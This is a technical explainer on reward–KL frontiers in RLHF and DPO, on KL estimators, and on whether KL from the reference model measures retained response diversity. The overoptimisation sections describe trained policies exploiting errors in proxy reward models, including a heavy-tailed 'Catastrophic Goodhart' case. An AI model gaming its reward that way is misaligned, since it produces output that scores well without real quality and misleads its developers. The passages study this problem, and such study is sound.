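# Reward–KL frontiers, and whether KL from the reference model tracks retained diversity

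## Policies, rewards, KL divergence and measures of diversity

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Training on preferences makes the responses that people judge better more likely and the rest less likely. Researchers often compare methods for this training by their average reward, which scores the quality of the responses, and their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference model, usually the model from which training began. A method that gains more reward at the same KL is considered better. Many readers also take a small KL as a sign that the model has kept the diversity of its responses. Whether they are right depends on what KL measures and which kind of diversity they mean.

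### From pretrained base to preference training

Developers train a chat model in stages. Pretraining on a very large amount of text produces the pretrained base, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the base on example responses, such as human-written summaries, by raising the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in them. Preference training normally starts from the SFT model. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and write π(y | x) for the probability it gives to response y after prompt x. The reference model, π_ref, is usually a frozen copy of the SFT model.

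*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a pipeline in which the SFT model produces two responses to a prompt and a human labeller marks the better one. To turn these choices into scores, researchers commonly assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and the labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A gap of zero between the rewards gives a probability of 50%, and a gap of one gives about 73%. Because only the gap matters, adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing, so rewards have no natural zero. Developers fit a reward model to the labellers' choices. This model is a neural network, often a language model that outputs a single number.

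### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

Take one prompt, and write p(y) for the policy's probability of response y and q(y) for the reference model's. Three sums over all possible responses describe the two distributions:

Entropy: H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

Cross-entropy: H(p, q) = −Σ p(y) log q(y)

KL divergence: KL(p || q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Entropy is the average negative log-probability of the policy's own samples, and it is zero when one response is certain. Cross-entropy is the same average, but with log-probabilities from the reference model. Each sum is over whole responses. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. A figure for the whole model is an average over prompts.

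Suppose that only two responses exist, A and B. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and training moves the policy to 0.9 and 0.1. Then:

H(p) = −(0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1) ≈ 0.325 nats

H(p, q) = −(0.9 log 0.7 + 0.1 log 0.3) ≈ 0.441 nats

KL(p || q) = 0.9 log (0.9/0.7) + 0.1 log (0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.116 nats

The third number is the second minus the first, and this holds for any two distributions, because the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms:

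KL(policy || reference) = cross-entropy − entropy

The identity shows that KL grows when the policy favours responses that the reference model finds improbable, which raises the cross-entropy, and when the policy concentrates on fewer responses, which lowers the entropy. A single KL figure does not separate these two effects, and it does not equal the entropy lost. The reference model in the example has an entropy of 0.611 nats, and the policy has lost 0.286 nats of it, nearly half, at a KL of only 0.116. The KL is smaller than the entropy loss because the policy moved towards the response that the reference model already preferred, which lowered the cross-entropy as well.

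KL is also not symmetric. The reverse KL, KL(policy || reference), averages over the policy's samples. The forward KL, KL(reference || policy), averages over the reference model's samples and is about 0.154 nats in the example. The two can differ greatly when the policy stops producing a response. If the policy always produces A, the reverse KL is only 0.357 nats, because B drops out of the average. The forward KL is infinite, because the policy gives zero probability to B, which the reference model still produces three times in ten. Preference training penalises the reverse KL, which is what "KL" means without a qualifier.

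Supervised fine-tuning minimises the forward KL from the example data to the model. Its loss is the cross-entropy of the example responses under the model. In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Lambert shows that this loss equals the forward KL plus the entropy of the data, which training cannot change.

### The KL-penalised objective

Preference training usually aims at a policy with high reward that stays near the reference model. The standard objective is to maximise

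expected reward − β · KL(π || π_ref)

where the policy's own responses to the training prompts supply both terms. The coefficient β sets the price of a nat in units of reward. At β = 0.1, a change that raises the average reward by 0.5 is worth making as long as it adds less than 5 nats of KL. A larger β holds the policy closer to the reference model. It remains a setting, though, and the KL that a trained policy turns out to have, its realised KL, is something one has to measure.

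Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. First, a reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was fitted to, so a policy that drifts far from them may get high scores for poor text. Second, the penalty is supposed to maintain the diversity of responses and stop the policy from collapsing onto single high-reward answers. This second reason is the common reading of KL, and the identity above gives it some support. Subtracting β · KL is the same as adding β times the policy's entropy and subtracting β times its cross-entropy with the reference model. The objective therefore rewards entropy, but it also penalises responses that have low probability under the reference model, and a policy can reduce the cross-entropy term by concentrating on the reference model's most likely responses.

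Some current recipes leave out the KL penalty. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a check, for example that a mathematical answer is right. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes the pipeline of Olmo 3, a family of open models: SFT, then DPO (explained below), then RLVR with no KL penalty. Lambert reports the same omission in the recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two open models of 2026, and notes that regularisation now targets drift from the model that generated the training samples more than drift from the reference model. One can still compute the KL of such a policy from its starting point, but no term in the objective penalises it.

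### What PPO and DPO do

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning method that trains on the policy's own samples. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) uses a typical setup. The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model and generates responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores each response, and the training code subtracts a KL penalty, usually β · [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)] for that response. A value function, an extra output layer on the same network, predicts the reward. The update then raises the probability of tokens that led to more reward than predicted and lowers the probability of those that led to less. PPO clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability, which removes the incentive to change the policy a lot in a single update. Then the policy generates new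 responses and the cycle repeats.

Clipping limits each step relative to the previous policy, whereas the KL penalty measures distance from the fixed reference model. Many small clipped steps can therefore add up to a large KL.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) dispenses with the reward model and with sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues start from the same KL-penalised objective, whose best policy has a known formula, and turn that formula round so that it expresses the reward through the policy: up to a constant for each prompt, r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry model gives a loss that one can compute directly from pairs. With y⁺ for the preferred and y⁻ for the rejected response, the DPO loss is the average over the dataset of

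−log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

Developers first collect labeled pairs of responses, ideally ones that the SFT model itself produced. They then adjust the policy by gradient descent on this loss while keeping the reference model fixed. If the pairs came from another model whose weights are unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and use it as the reference. Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the policy still ranks incorrectly.

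At the start of DPO training, the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.693 for every pair. Suppose that β = 0.1 and that training moves the log-ratio of the preferred response to +1 and that of the rejected response to −1. The loss drops to −log σ(0.2) ≈ 0.598. Log-ratios of −4 and −6 would give the same loss, although both responses would be much less likely than under the reference model. The loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of responses in the dataset, so it does not determine where the remaining probability goes. PPO estimates its KL penalty on samples from the current policy, but DPO has no such term, so measuring its realised KL requires sampling from the trained policy.

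### Measures of diversity

Diversity can mean variety among responses to the same prompt or variety among responses to different prompts. Kirk and colleagues measure both by drawing K responses to each of N prompts. Per-input diversity is the average diversity score of the N sets of K responses, while across-input diversity is the score of a single set containing the first response to every prompt. A model that always gives the same response to a given prompt has no per-input diversity, but its across-input diversity may be high because the prompts differ. Entropy and KL, as defined above, are computed from the probabilities of responses to each prompt and then averaged over prompts, so per-input diversity is their natural counterpart.

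A second distinction is between diversity of wording and diversity of meaning, which Tevet and Berant (2020) call form and content in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*. In their example, someone arrives late and asks what happened in the first 20 minutes. Five replies that all mean "not much" can have almost no words in common. Another five may range from "everything" to "nothing" to a complaint about the question. Both sets are diverse in form, but only the second is diverse in content. Entropy over whole responses does not capture this difference, because ten equally likely paraphrases of one answer have the same entropy (log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats) as ten equally likely answers that disagree.

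Entropy also requires the model's probabilities. The other common measures need only samples.

**Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD)** measure wording. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. The older distinct-n score divides the number of different n-grams in a set by the total number, which marks down longer texts, since words recur as a text goes on. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, divide instead by the number of different items one would expect if every token were a uniform random draw from the vocabulary:

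EAD = N / ( V · [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C] )

Here N is the number of distinct items, C is the total number of items and V is the size of the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has 10 words. A 10-word text with 6 distinct words scores 0.60 on distinct-n, and a 20-word text with 8 distinct words scores 0.40. Their EAD scores are 0.92 and 0.91. The correction is approximate because it assumes items are drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, and real text is far from uniform. Kirk and colleagues average the score over n from 1 to 5.

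**Mean embedding distance** measures how much responses differ in meaning. Sentence-BERT (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) turns each sentence into a vector, such that sentences with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The similarity of two responses is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and the diversity of a set is one minus the average cosine over all pairs. Identical responses score 0, and responses with unrelated vectors score about 1.

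**NLI diversity** measures variety by the logical relations between responses. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Stasaski and Hearst (2022), in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, run an NLI classifier on every ordered pair of responses, score each pair +1 for contradiction, 0 for neutrality or −1 for entailment, and add up the scores. Karouzos and colleagues use a rescaled version based on the classifier's probabilities, in which 0 means mutual entailment, 1 means neutrality and anything above 1 means net contradiction. Scores from the two versions are not comparable. Contradiction between responses may reflect several defensible positions on a contested question, but on a factual one it means that some of the answers are wrong.

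**The Vendi score** counts how many effectively different responses a set contains. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, put the similarities between n responses into an n × n matrix with ones on the diagonal and divide it by n. The eigenvalues λ of the result are non-negative and sum to one, so they behave like probabilities, and the score is the exponential of their entropy:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

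The Vendi score runs from 1, when all responses are identical, to n, when no two have anything in common. For two responses with similarity 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.325 nats, and the score is 1.38. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), a taxonomy of diversity measures, interprets the score as an effective number of unique elements. Average distance can't be read this way. If a large sample falls into 2, 4 or 8 equal groups, with identical responses within each group and unrelated responses across groups, the average distance rises from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875, while the Vendi score rises from 2 to 4 to 8. Studies often compute both from the same Sentence-BERT similarities, and Karouzos and colleagues point out that agreement between the two measures is then not independent confirmation.

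The sampling method affects all of these scores. A temperature below 1 sharpens the model's probabilities and makes the samples more alike. Kirk and colleagues sample at temperature 1, while Karouzos and colleagues use 0.6 and draw only from the most probable tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. A diversity score from samples drawn with these narrower settings describes a narrower distribution than the KL does when the KL is computed from the model's unmodified probabilities.

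None of the scores takes account of quality, and a set of random sentences would do well on most of them. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) therefore advises against judging diversity without it. For tasks with checkable answers, one remedy is to compute the score on correct responses only. Another is **pass@k**, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n ≥ k answers to a problem, counting the c correct ones, and averaging over problems

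1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 correct answers out of 10 and k = 5 this gives 0.78. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives 0.67, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.

Pass@k responds to diversity indirectly. If one model always solves half the problems in a test and never solves the rest, and a second has a 50% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, both have a pass@1 of 0.5. At k = 5, the first model still scores 0.5, but the second scores 0.97 because its attempts at the same problem vary in whether they succeed. Pass@k can also rise because answers improve without becoming more varied, so it is informative about diversity mainly when read alongside pass@1.

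## What a reward–KL frontier is

A reward–KL plot shows each trained policy as a point, with its KL from the reference model on the horizontal axis and its average reward on the vertical axis. The reward–KL frontier is the curve that shows the highest expected reward any policy can achieve at or below each KL value. This curve depends only on the reward function and the reference model, and no training method can produce a point above it. Papers also use "frontier" for the best points that one method, such as PPO, reached. Those points usually lie below the true frontier, and the gap is the additional reward that a policy could have achieved within the same KL.

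### The best policy for each β

For a single prompt, the KL-penalised objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Its maximum has a closed form. Multiply the reference probability of each response by exp(r(y)/β), then divide by the total so that the results sum to one:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

To see that this policy is the best one, solve for the reward, as DPO does: r(y) = β log [π\*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z. Put this into J, and the terms with the reference model cancel:

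J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π || π\*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is a KL divergence, which is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the only maximum. Lambert calls π\* the "reward-tilted reference". At β = 0.1, the tilt multiplies the odds of one response over another by e⁵ ≈ 148 if the first response's reward is 0.5 higher.

Each of these policies lies on the frontier. If π\* for some β has a KL of k, then any policy that earned more reward with a KL of k or less would have a higher J, which contradicts the result above. As β falls from very large values towards zero, the KL of π\* rises continuously from zero to the negative log-probability that the reference model gives to the top-reward responses. Varying β therefore traces the whole frontier.

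β is also the slope of the curve. At the point that belongs to β = 0.5, one more nat of KL buys reward at a rate of 0.5 per nat. Because β falls along the curve, the frontier is steep near the reference model and flattens as KL grows. The same reasoning holds for averages over many prompts if one β applies to all of them, and the best policy then spends more KL on the prompts where it brings more reward.

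### Only one policy at each point of the frontier

The KL divergence is strictly convex in the policy. An equal mixture of two different policies has the average of their rewards, but its KL is strictly below the average of their KLs. The penalised objective is therefore strictly concave.

Only one policy achieves the frontier reward within a given KL limit. If two different policies did, their mixture would have the same reward but a KL below the limit. Moving a little more probability to a better response could then raise the reward above the frontier without exceeding the limit, which is impossible.

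The argument requires a binding KL limit, meaning that allowing more KL would increase the achievable reward. Once a policy produces only top-reward responses, more KL cannot increase reward, and if several responses tie for the top, many policies achieve the highest reward.

Uniqueness matters for claims that a method increases diversity without lowering reward or raising KL. *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (Pan, Hong and colleagues, 2026) first shows that minimising KL at a required reward leads to the same formula as π\*. It then maximises entropy among policies with at least the reward of π\* and at most its KL, and presents the solution as having at least as much entropy as π\*. But only π\* satisfies both limits, so the solution is π\* itself, and any policy with more entropy must have lower reward or a larger KL. The paper's trained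 models did score higher on diversity than their baseline, but their training losses use freely chosen coefficients and do not hold the models to those limits.

### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with rewards 0, 1 and 2, and the reference model gives them probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. At β = 1, the tilted weights are 0.7, 0.2e ≈ 0.544 and 0.1e² ≈ 0.739. Dividing by their sum, 1.983, gives the probabilities in the third row of the table. The other rows are calculated the same way.

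| Policy | Probabilities | Reward | KL | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.80 |
| β = 2 | 0.54, 0.25, 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| β = 1 | 0.35, 0.27, 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.34 | 1.09 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.09, 0.19, 0.71 | 1.62 | 1.21 | 0.78 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.002, 0.035, 0.962 | 1.96 | 2.11 | 0.17 |

A reward–KL plot shows the reward and KL columns but omits entropy, which barely tracks KL here. Entropy first rises because the policy moves probability from the common response to the rare ones, and at β = 1 it almost reaches log 3 ≈ 1.10, the maximum for three responses. It then falls as the policy concentrates on the best response. At β = 0.5, the policy has nearly the same entropy as the reference model, despite a KL of 1.21.

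Trained models usually lie below the frontier, where reward and KL together do not determine the policy. For example, policies that assign probabilities (0.49, 0, 0.51) and (0.16, 0.66, 0.18) to three responses both have a reward of 1.02 and a KL of 0.66, so they occupy the same point on the plot. But their entropies are 0.69 and 0.88, and the first policy never produces the middle response.

The frontier also doesn't show how many different responses earn each reward. If we replace every response in the example with a thousand equally likely paraphrases that earn the same reward, Z and all the rewards and KLs in the table stay the same, but every entropy rises by log 1000 ≈ 6.9 nats. In general, the frontier for a prompt depends only on how rewards are distributed when the reference model generates the responses.

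### How practitioners draw the curve

Researchers can't sum over all of a real language model's possible responses, so they plot policies they have trained or sampled from and estimate each policy's KL from samples.

A common way to trace the frontier is to train several policies with different values of β and plot the final reward and KL of each. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares a new algorithm with PPO this way and reports that reward does not rise steadily with KL, which it attributes to noise in training. The true frontier cannot fall as KL grows, so any dip comes from the training runs.

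Because β does not fix the realised KL, *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) had to predict the final KL each β would produce in order to compare policies at equal KL. Policies trained on a transformed reward, which levels off at high scores, needed a smaller β to reach the same KL as those trained on the raw reward. Another option is to set a target KL and let the training code adjust β until the policy reaches it.

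Connecting checkpoints saved along a single run takes less compute, but it shows the optimiser's path, which need not follow the frontier. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) plots such paths for PPO and for a variant that rewards individual tokens. The PPO path ends in a hook because its KL overshoots and then comes back down as training converges. If a developer stops a run as soon as it reaches a target KL, the overshoot can end the run too early.

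The fourth way needs no training. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward. A larger n means a higher reward and a larger KL, so varying n produces a curve. Researchers usually take the KL from a formula:

KL(best-of-n || reference) = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula comes from ranking the reference model's responses by reward. If no two responses tie and each is very improbable, the rank of a random response is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n responses then has density n·uⁿ⁻¹ at rank u, and averaging log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over that density gives the KL. The KL is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16, and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

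*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami et al., 2024) shows that the formula is in general an upper bound on the KL. In its counterexample, there are two equally likely responses, one better than the other. The KL cannot exceed log 2 ≈ 0.69, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The error is large when the n samples are likely to contain repeats. The paper also proves that if no response has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the KL by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. This bound is negligible for long free-form text but may be large for short answers.

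An overstated KL puts best-of-n too far to the right on the plot and makes it look worse than it is. In the three-response example, best-of-2 has probabilities 0.49, 0.32 and 0.19, a reward of 0.70 and a true KL of 0.098. The frontier at that KL is at 0.72, so best-of-2 is close to optimal. The formula gives a KL of 0.193, where the frontier is at 0.86, so best-of-2 would appear to be well below the frontier.

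### The adaptive controller

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) plotted an early curve of this kind in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They used PPO to train GPT-2 models to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. In one test, the reward was a known function, a classifier's score for positive sentiment, so they could estimate the true frontier by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After two million training samples, PPO was still well below the estimated optimum, but longer training closed most of the gap. They could not extend the estimate to large KLs, where the best responses are too rare to appear in a sample. They also note in the caption that samples become less natural as reward rises.

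Ziegler and colleagues also had a practical problem. Runs with the same β and different random seeds ended at quite different KLs, which made them hard to compare. So they let a controller adjust β during training. After each step t, it computes the relative error and updates the coefficient:

e_t = clip( (KL_t − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2 )

β_{t+1} = β_t · (1 + 0.1 · e_t)

β grows when the KL is above the target and shrinks when it is below. The clipping limits each change to 2%. They set targets of 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 nats for vivid description, and for summarisation they kept β fixed. The idea was not entirely new, since Lambert points out that the original PPO paper of 2017 had a variant that doubled or halved its penalty around a target.

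The controller can also disrupt a run. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a PPO run whose reward began to fall partway through because the KL had grown so large that the penalty dominated. According to Lambert, recipes that keep the penalty have since returned to a small fixed β, and TRL, a widely used training library, has removed its adaptive controller.

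Ziegler and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty that Rafailov and colleagues later also gave. It protects against reward-model errors, and it rewards entropy, so diversity was part of the case for the penalty from early on. For the style tasks, they added that the penalty keeps the text coherent and on topic, which they did not ask the labellers to judge. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) also describes the penalty as an entropy regulariser that diversifies the generated tokens. Both papers describe the direction in which the penalty pushes the model during training, but they do not establish that the final KL measures diversity.

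The protective purpose shaped how researchers used KL. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) gives only this reason for the penalty. In *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024), the researchers discarded runs that ended above a KL of 20 as a rule of thumb, because in their experience such runs tended to exploit the reward with repetitive text.

### Reward and the square root of KL

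Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, plotted reward against KL for checkpoints from PPO runs on models of up to 52 billion parameters. Reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of KL, and the lines for models of different sizes were roughly parallel. The KL penalty coefficient was only 0.001 and KL was typically below 100, so the penalty typically subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward, and they suspected that it might be unnecessary.

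They explained the square root by considering small changes to the policy. When a policy moves slightly away from the reference model, its reward changes in proportion to the size of the move, but its KL changes in proportion to the square of that size. Reward therefore grows with the square root of KL as long as the move is small. They also guessed that the line might be an upper bound on the reward attainable at a given KL.

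Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a bound of this form for rewards that are normally distributed with standard deviation σ under the reference model. At a KL of K, the expected reward can rise by at most σ√(2K). In the proof, a standard inequality limits the gain for such rewards to K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t, and minimizing over t gives the bound.

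The closed-form optimum reaches the bound exactly. Tilting a normal reward distribution by exp(r/β) shifts its mean by σ²/β and gives a KL divergence K of σ²/(2β²) nats, so the gain equals σ√(2K). With σ = 1, a gain of 2 requires 2 nats and a gain of 4 requires 8. The curve would be the same whether each reward level corresponded to a handful of responses or to millions.

Bai et al. also tested whether the gains in reward reflected real improvement. They split the human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained the policy against one model and used the other to test it. The two models gave similar scores early in a run, but later the training model's scores became higher, a sign that the policy had begun to exploit that model's errors. A reward–KL curve based on the training model alone would have shown only steady improvement.

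### Overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this exploitation systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy, using PPO or best-of-n, and tracked the gold score.

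The proxy score kept rising with KL, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d = √KL, and a and b as fitted constants that differ between the two methods, the gold scores followed

best-of-n: R = d (a − b·d)

PPO: R = d (a − b·log d)

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and the PPO curve at d = exp(a/b − 1). In both, a describes the early gain and b the damage from exploiting the proxy. Larger proxies had a smaller b for PPO, so the gold score peaked at a larger d and reached a higher value. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the result at n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The PPO form cannot be right very close to the reference model, because its slope is infinite there.

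In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", Gao and colleagues described KL as "a resource to be spent" and found that PPO used far more of it than best-of-n for the same change in gold score. They concluded that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation between different algorithms. Some changes to a policy add KL without affecting reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal with little added KL. The same caution applies to any plot that compares two training methods by KL, including Rafailov and colleagues' frontier for DPO and PPO.

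Gao and colleagues ran most of their PPO experiments without a KL penalty. In one experiment they varied the penalty and found that the gold score depended only on the policy's KL. A penalised run followed the same gold curve but stopped at an earlier point, much like an unpenalised run ended early. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given KL, so penalised and unpenalised policies at the same point on the gold curve were still different policies. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, so it does not show that penalties and early stopping are equivalent in general.

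### How large the KL budget should be

Later work has kept the idea of a KL budget but revised the estimates of its size. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested the PPO formula on DPO and related methods. The formula still fitted when GPT-4's judgements replaced the gold score, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. Although these methods have no explicit reward model, quality still declined at high KL.

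The budget can fail altogether if the reward model makes rare but enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty does not protect against heavy-tailed errors, in which extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose the reference model produces a response with a proxy reward above one million only once in 10¹² samples. A policy that does so once in a thousand samples gains about 1,000 in average proxy reward, at a KL of about 0.02 nats. This policy would look excellent on a reward–KL plot even if its true quality had not improved.

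The safe KL budget also seems to vary between models, so a limit found on one may be wrong for another. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score peaked at almost the same KL for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. But in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model overoptimised severely at KLs that were harmless for the 1-billion and 6.9-billion models. The Pythia runs rewarded entropy and had no reference model in the objective, so their training differed from that of Gao and colleagues.

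*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that a tight KL limit caps how good the policy can become when the reference model is poor, while a looser limit lets the policy exploit the proxy reward.

In the model of Aouad and colleagues, the attainable true reward grows in proportion to √min(log M, K), where M is the number of preference comparisons and K is the KL budget. Once K exceeds roughly log M, more optimisation brings no further gains with the same data and only risks exploiting the proxy. Collecting 500 times as many comparisons would therefore raise the useful KL budget by only about log 500 ≈ 6.2 nats.

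They tested the dependence on data with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score and log M explained 99.0%, which hardly separates the two, but √log M fitted better for the larger proxies. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. The experiments used best-of-n and reweighted samples from the reference model, and the rule has yet to be tested on policies trained with PPO or DPO.

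The budget reading also fits recent recipes that omit the KL penalty. Lambert explains that the penalty now plays a smaller role because verifiable rewards are much harder to overoptimise than reward models. That is a reason to drop a safeguard against exploitation, but it is unrelated to whether the trained model still gives varied responses.

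## How KL is estimated and when two values can be compared

Researchers have to estimate KL from samples because, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. They draw responses from the policy, compute the log-probability of each under the policy and the reference model, and average a function of the two log-probabilities.

A useful identity, the chain rule, splits the KL between whole responses into contributions from single tokens:

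KL(π || π_ref) = E[ Σ_t KL( π(· | x, y_<t) || π_ref(· | x, y_<t) ) ]

Here y_<t is the part of the response before token t, and the average E is over responses from the policy. Each term in the sum ranges only over the vocabulary, so we can compute it exactly and only need to sample the prefixes y_<t.

### k1, k2 and k3

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three estimators that need only the two probabilities of each sampled response. With w = π_ref(y)/π(y), they are

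k1 = −log w

k2 = (log w)²/2

k3 = w − 1 − log w

The table applies them to the earlier example, where responses A and B have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 under the reference model and 0.9 and 0.1 under the policy. The true KL in this example is 0.116 nats.

| Estimator | Value if the sample is A | Value if it is B | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.251 | −1.099 | 0.116 | 0.405 |
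| k2 | 0.032 | 0.603 | 0.089 | 0.172 |
| k3 | 0.029 | 0.901 | 0.116 | 0.262 |

k1 is the log-ratio from the definition of KL, so its mean is correct, but single values vary widely and can be negative although KL cannot. k2 is never negative and varies least, but its mean is 24% too low here. k3 adds w − 1 to k1. This term averages to zero over the policy's samples, because Σ π(y) · π_ref(y)/π(y) = Σ π_ref(y) = 1, and it offsets much of the variation in k1. Since log w never exceeds w − 1, k3 cannot be negative either.

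Schulman tested the estimators on two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. When their means were 0.1 apart, the true KL was 0.005. The standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true KL, while that of k2 and k3 was 1.42 times, and k2 had a bias of only 0.2%. A standard error of 10% of the true KL would require 40,000 samples with k1 and about 200 with k3. When the means were 1 apart, the true KL was 0.5 and the bias of k2 grew to 25%. The standard deviation of k3 was then 1.7 times the true KL, only slightly better than 2 times for k1. Schulman concluded that k3 seemed strictly better than k2.

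k3 has a weakness that matters for diversity. The mean of w is 1 only if the policy can still produce everything that the reference model produces. If the policy always answers A, the true KL is 0.357, but k3 gives 0.057 on every sample. The shortfall is 0.3, exactly the probability that the reference model gives to B. The same happens in practice if the policy merely makes B very rare. At a probability of 0.0001, a thousand samples contain no B nine times out of ten, and k3 again reports 0.057, while k1 is almost exactly right. Training code usually applies k3 to each token and adds up the results, so such shortfalls can accumulate over a response.

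Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, found a large error of this kind. They used DPO to train a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews and drew 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts. With one response per prompt, k1 gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3, computed from the probabilities of whole responses, gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. They traced k3's high variance to negative reviews, which were probable under the reference model but rare under the policy, so w was very large whenever one was sampled. They attributed k3's low mean to numerical instability.

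Their own estimator uses the chain rule. It samples responses as before, but at each position it computes the exact KL between the two next-token distributions instead of using only the token the policy sampled. Statisticians call this Rao–Blackwellization. The mean stays correct, the estimate cannot be negative, and the variance is never higher than that of k1. In the film-review test, the standard deviation fell from 0.16 to 0.11, about the same reduction as doubling the number of samples. The method adds little computation because the model computes the full next-token distribution anyway, and *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) uses it in training for the same reason.

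The choice of estimator can also move a reward–KL frontier. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with k1-style gradients and 18 with gradients from the new estimator, at values of β from 0.01 to 0.1. Models trained with the new estimator made up 76% of the points on the combined frontier and 95% of those with a KL below 5 nats. Both groups used the same objective and learning algorithm, so a gap between two published frontiers may come from the implementation of the KL penalty.

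### The value of KL and its gradient

Training needs the gradient of the KL, which gives the change in KL for a small change in the policy's parameters. A good estimator of the value does not automatically supply it. The parameters affect the KL twice, since they determine the log-ratio of each response and also how often the policy produces that response. For an estimator k with the correct mean, the gradient therefore has two parts:

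∇KL = E[∇k] + E[k · ∇log π(y)]

Adding k to the loss and applying automatic differentiation gives only the first part of the gradient. Subtracting k from the reward, as in the PPO setup described earlier, gives only the second.
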